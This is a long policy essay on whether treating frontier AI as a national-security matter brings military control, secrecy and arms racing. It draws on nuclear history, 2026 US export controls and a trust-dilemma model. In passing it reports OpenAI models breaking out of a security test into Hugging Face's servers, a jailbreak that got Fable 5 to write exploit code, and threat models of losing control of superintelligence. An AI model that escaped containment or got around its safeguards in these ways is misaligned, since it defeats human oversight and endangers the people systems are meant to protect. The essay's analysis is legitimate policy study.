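Futerman applied Sears's thesis to *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner expected companies to reach AGI within a few years and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, soon afterwards. He predicted that the American government would take over the work in a programme he called "the Project". He called his outlook "AGI realism", which had three tenets: governments should treat superintelligence as a national security issue, the United States must stay ahead, and it must not botch the job.

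By Futerman's count, "national security" appears 31 times in Aschenbrenner's essay and "humanity" six times. Aschenbrenner uses the word "existential" seven times, but only once does it clearly refer to a danger that AI poses to humanity. Three of the other uses concern an "existential race" with China. He was most worried that China or another adversary would steal the models that could automate AI research. Futerman therefore reads the essay as treating China as the threat and the United States as the thing to protect. Aschenbrenner writes, for example, that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win".

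Word counts are a crude measure, because an essay meant to persuade officials in Washington will mention national security often. Aschenbrenner also discusses keeping AI under control. But the counts fit the rest of his argument, which treats an American lead as the main condition for safety.

Futerman made the more ambitious claim that such writing helps create the race it describes. If officials believe that national survival depends on superintelligence, they will fund it and classify it, and Chinese officials will notice and do the same. Futerman also thought superintelligence might cost so much that only a frightened state would pay for it, in which case persuading states not to panic would delay it by years.

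Later events weaken that last point. By July 2026 the leading AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, without a government takeover. Commercial competition was enough to drive a race. National-security writing may still have made the race faster or more hostile, but Futerman does not measure how much.

Some readers who commented on Futerman's critique defended Aschenbrenner. One pointed out that he wanted a lead partly so that it could be used for safety. With a lead of a year or two, the United States could pause for six months to make its systems safe, but a lead of a month or two would leave no time. Futerman doubts that a government would ever use its lead this way, since officials who believe survival depends on supremacy will find it hard to stop while they are ahead. Another reader was starting to agree with Aschenbrenner because political opposition seemed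 to block any other sensible action. Futerman replied that the poor prospects of a humanity-centred campaign are no reason to endorse a worse strategy. The reader then asked what alternative remained if neither a pause nor such a campaign was likely to succeed. Futerman's original critique had offered a partial answer, which was that technical standards and model testing do not require an emergency.

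In early 2025, a student of international relations made a different case against AGI realism, arguing that a technological lead rarely settles wars because states fight most of them with limited means for limited ends. The United States spent $2.3 trillion fighting a far poorer enemy in Afghanistan and still lost. A country that sought lasting dominance could also drive others to band together against it.

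The same critic thought it was probably too late to keep AI out of security policy, but that people could still choose which parts went in. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model in January 2025, Americans worried that it was Chinese, but the critic thought they should have worried more that anyone could download it. Separate categories for different dangers might have helped, as the distinction between strategic and tactical nuclear weapons did. But the critic is wrong that this distinction led to strict rules for tactical weapons. American and Russian treaties limited strategic weapons and left most short-range ones unrestricted. Still, negotiators made progress by choosing one category to limit, and a security agenda for AI could be just as selective.

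### How well the cases support the thesis

Sears's argument has a problem because its definition of failure includes a poor outcome. According to the dissertation, macrosecuritization fails when somebody with a claim to be heard warns of a threat to humanity but does not bring about "a response by states that is sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger". Futerman at first wrote that national framing is "definitionally" dangerous if it leads to this failure. A reader objected that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition.

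Futerman accepted that the wording was poor and the definition "quite slippery". States might, for example, ignore the warning about humanity and still deal with the danger for other reasons. But Futerman maintained that the important claim is that the national account's success caused the poor response, and that this can be tested. To test it fairly, a researcher would have to decide which account was winning before looking at the outcome. Otherwise, the researcher might infer from an arms race that the national account had won, and then blame that account for the arms race.

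There are also only ten cases, and they are not independent trials, because four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. The AI case was still unfolding when Sears died, so it can't count for or against his theory. Two Chinese scholars, Su and Jia (2025), warn against drawing lessons for AI from nuclear history in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy"). They argue that the analogy hides real differences between the two technologies and that a Cold War frame leaves out everyone except the two superpowers. A theory about great powers explains little about the companies that own most frontier AI, whereas governments owned the bomb in 1946.

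The most serious difficulty is that causation may run the other way. Sears's three conditions include the balance of power and the strength of domestic interests. If those conditions decide which account prevails, the account may be more a symptom of rivalry than a cause of it, and changing the vocabulary would achieve little. Biological weapons and ozone both fit this suspicion, because concern for humanity prevailed where restraint required little sacrifice. Generals had little use for biological weapons, and the American company DuPont came to support limits on the ozone-depleting chemicals it sold while it was developing substitutes.

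Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, look for the cause in the system of sovereign states. They studied the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992, and found that policymakers working within that system tend to "eternalize" global threats, treating them as permanent features of the world. If this explanation is right, a better speech by Baruch would not have saved the atomic plan.

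A commenter on Futerman's critique similarly suggested that, for AI, military and economic incentives could matter as much as rhetoric or more. Futerman accepts that material facts make an issue easier or harder to securitize but holds that what people come to believe is decisive. The national account and weak cooperation tend to occur together in the ten cases, but the cases cannot settle whether rhetoric or incentives matter more. The Baruch Plan shows how a dispute over who disarms first can defeat a proposal that both sides had reasons to want.

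### Humanity-centred language in 2026

Language about protecting the nation and language about protecting humanity both appeared in 2026, sometimes in the same text. In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") (青原, 2026). Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. Qing added that such risks cross borders and that no country can manage them alone.

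Later in the essay, Qing makes a version of the securitization objection. Qing writes that "certain countries" treat AI as a security matter across the board, impose export controls and form exclusive clubs, and that this erodes trust between the major powers and holds up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. The complaint is plainly aimed at the United States. 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a digest published on the journal's website eleven days later, kept the warning about human survival but left out this complaint.

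The same combination had appeared in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a security test and into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) blamed America's market-led policy, called for keeping AI under human control, and opposed stretching the idea of national security to cover AI.

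According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called the November passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and Qing does not call for AI development to slow down. In securitization theory, the essay is at most a securitizing move, because it names humanity as the thing under threat but asks for no emergency measure.

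American AI workers had gone a little further in July, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Clark reproduces the text in *Import AI 467* and counts the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence among the signatories. The signatories warned that AI progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to back international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier".

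The open letter's signatories named no enemy, and the danger they described would affect everyone. They wanted the means to coordinate a slowdown later, as thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but did not ask for one now. That request is closer to riskification than to declaring an emergency. The letter is also evidence that people can raise the gravest dangers of AI without presenting another country as the threat, though the signatories needed a national government to act on their behalf.

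### Who speaks for humanity

Some scholars distrust the humanity-centred account as well. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, replied to Sears that a campaign to secure humanity is itself a securitizing move, and that somebody has to decide what humanity needs. That would probably be the states and experts who are already powerful. Hobson and Corry fear rule by "a global security elite", with particular interests "posing as humanity".

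They also doubt that security practices can shift so easily from protecting the nation to protecting humanity. Modern security institutions grew out of war ministries in the 1940s, and their habits of secrecy and of suspending normal rules might survive a change of mission. Treating long-term risks as security matters could spread emergency measures further, because such risks never fully pass. As an example of where this may end, they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world", which considers worldwide surveillance and preventive policing as protection against technologies that could destroy civilisation.

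Both 2026 texts partly support this criticism. Qing expresses concern for humanity, but also praises a new AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai and complains about controls that hurt Chinese firms. The heads of leading AI companies signed the employees' statement, and slower frontier development might protect their companies' lead. A warning can serve the speaker's interests and still be correct. But whoever controls the mechanisms for pacing AI would have great power over everyone else's research, and an appeal to human survival makes that power hard to question.

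This criticism supports part of step 2, since protecting humanity could also centralise control and increase secrecy, but it supports step 3 much less. A government that regards uncontrolled AI as the enemy gains nothing by building it before its rival, unless it believes that only its own engineers can build it safely. Aschenbrenner believed something close to this about America, and such a belief can turn concern for humanity back into a national race.

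### What rivals protect when they negotiate

The objection is therefore strongest against national framing, which strategic stability dialogues tend to produce. Each delegation represents a state, and its job is to make sure that the other side cannot destroy that state's nuclear forces. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences, the United States and the Soviet Union recognised that nuclear war would have "devastating consequences for all mankind". That danger gave them a reason to negotiate, but national security determined the terms, which limited the launchers, interceptors and radars on each side.

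Yet in the treaty both governments agreed to restrain themselves. Each accepted limits because a rival that feared for its own missiles might build more of them or fire them early. National framing led to cooperation here because both sides thought neither could safely win. Futerman makes a similar argument about superintelligence. If it threatened to make nuclear deterrence useless, the country falling behind might attack before that happened, so even a selfish government would have reason to hold back. An agreement might also be easier than in 1946, because nobody has superintelligence yet and neither side would have to surrender it first.

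The subjects delegates discuss would then matter more than whether they mention humanity. Talks about AI systems that could expose both countries' nuclear forces would draw attention to a shared danger. The objection is strongest against talks about whose models are more capable, because these would encourage each side to measure its lead. The wide proposal for frontier AI includes both subjects, and officials trained to count a rival's weapons will probably find comparing models more familiar.

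## Whether security framing brings military control and secrecy

Step 2 of the objection holds that when governments present an issue as a matter of national survival, it passes to the military and becomes more secret. But military control and secrecy spread by different means, and a government can produce either one without the other. After 1945, the American law that moved control of the atomic bomb from the army to civilians also imposed a sweeping secrecy rule. In June 2026, a civilian department similarly restricted two frontier AI models by private letter.

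### How control moves

A military can gain control of a technology by paying for it. The US Army ran the wartime Manhattan Project and spent about $2 billion on it. The Army chose the sites, hired the contractors and decided which scientists could talk to each other. The Pentagon has much less financial leverage over frontier AI companies. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, a small amount compared with what these companies spend on their models.

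Governments can also use legal powers to influence companies that don't need their funding. The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War, lets the president make firms put government orders ahead of other work. In February 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use it against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but apparently dropped the threat and banned purchases from the company instead, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs site. Officials can also use procurement as leverage by demanding changes to a product as a condition of buying it.

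Control can also go to whoever prepares and conducts the talks. This is the only route to control that a security venue affects directly, since nuclear and defence officials would probably take over from the Treasury, which has led the American side of AI talks with China so far.

Talks can still strengthen a military indirectly. When John F. Kennedy sought the Senate's approval in 1963 for a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground, the Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on a vigorous programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories and readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere. Kennedy agreed. Critics of AI talks could fairly expect generals to set similar conditions for supporting an AI agreement.

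### How secrecy grows

American officials can ordinarily classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. They cannot classify a company's research just because it looks dangerous, though they can require secrecy when the company works for them under a classified contract.

Export rules reach private research more easily. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California counts as exporting it, so an export rule can limit which of a laboratory's staff may see the technology, depending on their nationality. The Commerce Department can also impose such a rule on a single company by private letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has often sent these "is-informed" letters to American sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, requiring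 licences for sales to particular buyers. Public rules often follow the letters.

Vetting further limits who can take part, because security clearances generally go to citizens and AI companies employ many researchers from abroad. People with clearances must submit some of their writing for official review, often even after they leave the job. Scientists may also stop publishing on a subject before anyone forbids it, because they can't tell what is allowed.

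All this makes arms control harder. A government will accept limits only if it can check that its rival keeps them, and it has to let the rival check in return. Satellites eased the problem for missiles, since each side could count the other's silos without entering its territory. They help less with AI, because they can show where a data centre is but not what its chips are computing. Inspectors would need computing records or access to hardware, which companies and intelligence agencies guard closely.

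Yet negotiations have sometimes loosened secrecy. At the first strategic arms limitation talks, which began in 1969, Soviet diplomats learned about their own country's weapons from the Americans, who described Soviet missile forces in some detail. General Nikolai Ogarkov took one of the American delegates aside and asked him not to discuss such things in front of the civilians on the Soviet side.

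Talks could bring both the transparency that defenders promise and the secrecy that critics warn of, because governments can be open with a rival without being open with the public. Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged detailed data on their nuclear forces twice a year, but the public saw little more than totals. An AI agreement could similarly reassure Chinese generals while leaving American legislators and outside scientists uninformed.

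### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

When the war ended, the army controlled the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had divided the work so that most people knew only their own part. Even so, within a week of the attack on Hiroshima the army published a technical history of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Groves wanted to satisfy public curiosity and to mark the limit of what scientists could say.

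War Department lawyers had already drafted a law for peacetime. On 3 October 1945 Representative Andrew May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it. The May–Johnson bill would have created a part-time commission of nine and an administrator to run its daily work, and serving officers could have held these posts. It would have given the commission broad power over atomic research and set long prison terms for people who broke its security rules. May's committee held one day of hearings and added a second only after scientists protested.

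The scientists disagreed about the bill. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence supported it, partly because they wanted a law quickly. Many younger colleagues in Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos had spent the war under Groves's rules and feared that the bill would make those rules permanent. They formed associations and went to Washington to lobby against it. By the end of the year President Truman, whose administration had backed the bill, had turned against it.

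Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, introduced a rival bill on 20 December. It gave control of atomic energy to a full-time commission of five civilians. Its section titled "Dissemination of Information" let scientists publish basic research freely.

In February 1946, while McMahon's committee was still working on the bill, the public learned that Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected the previous September with evidence that Soviet agents had penetrated the wartime atomic project. The senators then rewrote the bill's section on information and renamed it "Control of Information". They also accepted Senator Arthur Vandenberg's proposal for a committee of officers that the commission would have to consult on military matters. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August, and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the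 army on 1 January 1947.

The Act created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, unless the commission decided that publication would do no harm. Restricted data were secret from the moment they existed, even if a scientist with no government connection had worked them out, whereas a document is ordinarily classified only when an official decides that it is secret. Lawyers came to call such information "born secret". The FBI had to investigate people before they could see restricted data, and anyone who disclosed the data in order to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

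The secrecy also applied to allies. British scientists had helped build the bomb, but the Act ended most of the wartime cooperation. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952.

Civilians therefore won formal control in the same months that secrecy tightened, which makes it hard to argue that military control and secrecy arrive together. A critic can fairly reply that the civilians' control was weak. The commission's main work was making bombs for the armed forces, and the American arsenal grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960. But that also means that keeping a civilian department in charge of AI would not be enough to give critics what they want.

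The United Nations took up atomic energy while Congress was working on the bill, but the spy scandal, rather than the talks, turned the senators towards secrecy. If anything, the talks led to some disclosure, because the State Department published the Acheson committee's plan, including its technical reasoning. The Act barred the government from sharing information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress found that effective international safeguards existed, so American secrecy would probably have loosened if the negotiators in New York had succeeded.

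### Lower standards for military AI

Some researchers worry less about who controls military AI than about how safe it has to be. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that nobody with democratic authority has set risk thresholds for AI, the levels of danger above which somebody must act. As a result, they say, technologists have set their own thresholds and have used talk of an arms race with China to justify lax ones.

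Their model of better practice is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people already accept in everyday life. He held that engineers should estimate the risks and society should decide which to accept. He considered it a sign of autocracy when experts made that decision themselves.

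Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of "safety revisionism". By this they mean using established terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" more loosely, so that a model can appear to meet defence standards without doing so. They expect this to harm the United States, because adversaries could exploit unreliable models in weapons and infrastructure. It could also harm civilians, since military safety standards sometimes set precedents for civilian ones.

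This argument supports the critics' general worry about security framing, but the power it describes passes from elected bodies to companies, not to the military. Starr's own career also complicates the story. He developed his methods during a nuclear arms race that he took seriously, so rivalry with the Soviet Union did not stop Americans from setting strict limits. Khlaaf and Myers West want military AI to meet the standards that defence engineers already use for other systems. They object to urgency being used as an excuse to skip those standards, and they accuse people in industry and research of doing this, not diplomats.

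### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic partly concerned how reliable a model must be before soldiers use it. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. After months of negotiation failed, President Trump announced a government-wide ban on the company's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

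Such a designation lets the government exclude a supplier from contracts on security grounds. Hegseth issued two under different laws and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. That order would have extended the Pentagon's power as a buyer into the civilian market. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

Two courts then reached different results. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of the designations, along with the ban and the order to contractors. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety and wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which Lin thought inconsistent with a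 real fear of sabotage. Officials had also been looking for ways to use Mythos, the company's most powerful model, against cyber threats, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Both rulings can stand because the two designations rest on separate laws, but the judges disagreed about why the government acted.

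On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The September ruling still stood on 20 November. Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely at that point, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*. The full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

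The Pentagon had a legitimate concern, because a military that relies on a model needs to know that the supplier will not withdraw it in the middle of an operation. Lawfare, which thought the designation went beyond the law, accepted that Claude raised some concerns of this kind. But the Pentagon also used security law against a company that would not drop its safety limits, which is about as clear an attempt at military control as critics of securitization could cite. The attempt had not succeeded by the time of the September ruling, since Anthropic had kept both limits.

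Much of the dispute took place in public, through social media posts, court filings and long judicial opinions, so the push for military control brought little secrecy in this case. A security venue also played no part in causing the dispute, which began over the terms on which the Pentagon could use Claude. The Pentagon would have wanted fewer restrictions whether or not American diplomats were discussing AI with China.

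### The June 2026 access directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who use it to defend software. Three days later the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. The rule covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

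Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off access for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that Lutnick had given no specific details of the security concern. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he had cited a general concern, the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models.

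The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 find several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models, including some much weaker ones, and all of them could write the same code. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

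Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the power it was using. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked that power. Lutnick also relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, yet he applied the restriction to all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries.

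The process was hard to see from outside. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the department did not publish the letter, and the public could read it only after Bloomberg printed it on 16 June. Two days later, in a letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress asked the department whether it had carried out the review and given the public notice that the law requires before officials control an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no review across government and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

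The restriction lasted eighteen days. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, and on 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to new models, advance copies of its reports on misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research.

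This episode strongly supports step 2's claim about secrecy, because officials invoked national security and took a widely used product off the market on evidence the public could not examine. It supports the claim about military control much less, because a civilian department gave the order and a testing office in that department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the old and new safeguards.

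Diplomacy is an unlikely cause. Trump and Xi had agreed to pursue strategic stability the month before, but neither Lutnick's stated grounds nor Anthropic's account involves talks with China. Fear of China clearly mattered, but officials would have had it without any talks.

### Why restrictions outlast the alarm

The June controls ended, but some of what came with them stayed. In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht explains why this is likely to keep happening. Officials ask whether someone could steal a model, copy its abilities or get past its safeguards. Companies can answer only that this is unlikely or would take time, but intelligence officials and worried politicians want more certainty. So officials impose a restriction that goes too far, critics force them to soften it, and the weaker version stays in place.

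The June episode fits this account. Anthropic's promises of early access remained after the licensing rule disappeared. In the same month, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small set of approved customers. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government had requested this. No law required OpenAI to agree. Leicht thinks no sensible developer will now risk releasing a frontier model without asking the government first.

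Classification can make such arrangements hard to undo. Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary government previews of powerful models. The threshold for which models qualify is classified, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Leicht adds that the order assigns the task of defining those models to the National Security Agency, part of the Defence Department. Once the important facts are secret, an intelligence agency can argue that only its own staff know enough to make decisions, and outsiders without a clearance cannot check the claim.

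The executive order is probably the best American evidence that military control and secrecy over frontier AI can grow together. RUSI also warns that without a published standard, each company has to negotiate with the government alone, and a company that the Pentagon has just blacklisted is in a poor position to refuse a "voluntary" request.

Leicht is partly making a forecast, and a few months of American policy cannot confirm it. He concedes that governments sometimes fail to control a technology, as the American government did when it tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. Encryption software was easy to copy, but frontier AI depends on expensive chips in large data centres, so he expects governments to find it easier to control.

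The pressures Leicht describes come mostly from incidents and domestic groups. Treasury Secretary Bessent became involved because small banks feared AI-assisted hacking. If Leicht is right, keeping AI out of nuclear talks would do little to stop the restrictions from building up. But his point about classification should worry supporters of such talks. A nuclear dialogue would produce secret papers too, and the officials cleared to read them would gain the same advantage in arguments with everyone else.

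### What secrecy can protect

Some secrecy about frontier AI is easy to defend. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies it gets the finished product without paying to develop it. The thief then needs only chips to run the model, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium. On this comparison, weights may deserve even tighter protection than bomb designs did in 1946.

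Misuse is a serious problem too. In late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an attack on about thirty targets, according to an Anthropic account cited by RUSI. A researcher who publishes a working jailbreak before the company can block it may help the next attackers. If a developer releases a powerful model's weights, anyone can train the safeguards out of it, and nobody can undo the release.

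These are good reasons to hide weights and unrepaired flaws, but weaker reasons to hide the rules officials use to decide who may use a model. RUSI contrasts the classified American threshold with the European Union's AI Act, which states publicly when regulators may demand documents from a developer and test its models. A public threshold could let developers design models to score just below it, but it would also let companies prepare and let courts check whether officials applied it fairly. In June, secrecy may even have slowed the repair, because Anthropic had to reconstruct the problem from what officials had told it aloud and from a report it believed was the source.

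McMahon's first bill had separated basic science from technical information about weapons. The senators dropped that distinction after the spy scandal and made nearly everything in the field secret by default. A narrower AI rule could protect the weights of the most capable models and leave the criteria, the test methods and most of the research open.

### Rules that remain civilian and public

Security agencies do not run most of American AI policy. Anthropic worked on the June executive order with the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the White House offices for science and cyber policy, as well as with national security agencies. Leicht points to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had seemed close to being shut down, as proof that officials will involve a civilian body again if it is competent enough. He also wants Congress to pass a law soon, because it would make officials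 more hesitant to act alone.

State governments have moved faster and in public, and two of their laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, give the military no role. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

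Secrecy could still grow under civilian rules such as California's law. Companies may black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify what they remove. If frontier AI joined a nuclear agenda, critics could watch whether companies began to remove more in the name of national security.

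## Whether security framing speeds up the race

Step 3 of the objection holds that rivals react to military control and secrecy by racing faster. If they didn't react, military control and secrecy would be a domestic problem. The reasoning behind step 3 comes from the security dilemma, an idea international relations scholars developed to explain why countries that want peace still build up arms.

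### The security dilemma

Each government sees the other's precautions as a threat and responds with its own, so both can end up poorer and no safer even if neither meant to attack. The American political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when outsiders can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress, for example, worries neighbours less than a tank does because it can't move.

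Frontier AI does poorly on Jervis's second condition, that states can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. A model that finds software flaws can help a country repair its own networks or break into someone else's. The political scientist Sarah Kreps points out in the 2025 Perry World House and RAND volume that AI is also harder to count than missiles. Companies set much of the pace of AI development, so a foreign government could mistake a product launch for state policy.

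Framing could matter because officials can see so little that they have to go by what their rivals say and who is in charge. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) argues that an us-versus-them framing wins government support for AI but also gives China a reason to join a risky arms race.

The dilemma applies only to states that mainly want to be safe. If one state wants to dominate its rival, the rival's alarm is justified, and reassurance won't remove it.

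### A game of restraint

A small game makes the argument more exact. Two states each decide whether to restrain their frontier AI or race. The invented payoffs below are for one state, and the rival faces the same ones.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

If a state knew its rival would show restraint, it would do the same, since 4 is better than 3. If it knew its rival would race, it would race too, since 2 is better than 0. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does.

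In practice the state has to guess whether its rival will show restraint. Let *p* be the probability that it does. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 4*p*, and racing has an expected payoff of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, so *p* has to be above 2/3.

Suppose that security framing persuades officials that a lead in AI would decide the nation's fate. They then value being the only racer at 3 + *w* instead of 3, and the state restrains itself only if *p* is above 2/(3 − *w*). With *w* at 0.5, it needs to be 80% sure that its rival will restrain itself. With *w* at 1, a lone racer does as well as a state in mutual restraint, so any doubt about the rival makes it race. With *w* above 1, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. These changes come only from how much officials think winning is worth, since the technology and the rival's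 intentions stay the same.

Supporters of talks can use the same game. Suppose each state starts out 60% sure that the other will hold back. Restraint then has an expected value of 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race. If talks raise trust to 70%, the values become 2.8 for restraint and 2.7 for racing, and both hold back. But if the same talks also add *w* = 0.5 to the value of winning, the expected value of racing rises to 3.05, and both keep racing despite the greater trust. At 70% trust, both hold back only if *w* is below 1/7, or about 0.14. The dispute over step 3 therefore depends on how much trust the talks build and how much they raise the value of winning, and nobody has measured either.

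Different kinds of alarm also have different effects. If officials fear being left behind, the payoff for restraining alone might fall from 0 to −1, which raises the required trust from 2/3 to 3/4. Enough trust can still overcome this fear, however strong it is, but no amount of trust can justify restraint if the prize for winning is big enough. Fear of the race itself lowers the required trust. If both governments concluded that accidents would reduce their payoff from racing by 0.5, whether or not they won, the required trust would fall to 1/2, and their initial 60% would be enough.

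### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that governments have good reason for this last kind of fear. They start from the premises of people who want America to race, which are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states are well-informed and care most about their own survival. They argue that if these premises are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

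The first danger is that a country falling behind might start a war. If China could steal America's research, it would have less reason to attack, but America would gain no lead. America might avoid an attack by keeping the project secret, but Katzke and Futerman think that its buildings, energy use and supply chains would reveal it. China might also hold off if it expected to win the race, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

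The second danger is losing control of the system, since one that could defeat every army would also threaten the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in ability, because rivals could keep up with slow progress, and that a sudden leap leaves engineers the least time to work out how to control the system. The third danger is that whoever controlled such a system could overpower the rest of the country, so an American victory could end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

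Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both restrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would contradict their text.) With these payoffs, a state should restrain if it thinks the chance that its rival will restrain is greater than one in nine. Inspections could therefore work even if they were far from perfect.

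Another example in the same paper leads to the opposite conclusion. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it will build. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China wouldn't build one. This example requires much more trust than the previous one because it leaves out the risks of war and of tyranny at home. The case for restraint depends on officials also taking those risks seriously.

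This complicates step 3. A government that accepted the whole security argument, including the claim that building superintelligence could start a war, might restrain itself. The government most likely to race is one that accepts only the claim that superintelligence would win wars. A strategic stability dialogue is a natural place for such a government to hear about the risk of starting one, since the dialogue's members already worry about what a frightened nuclear power might do.

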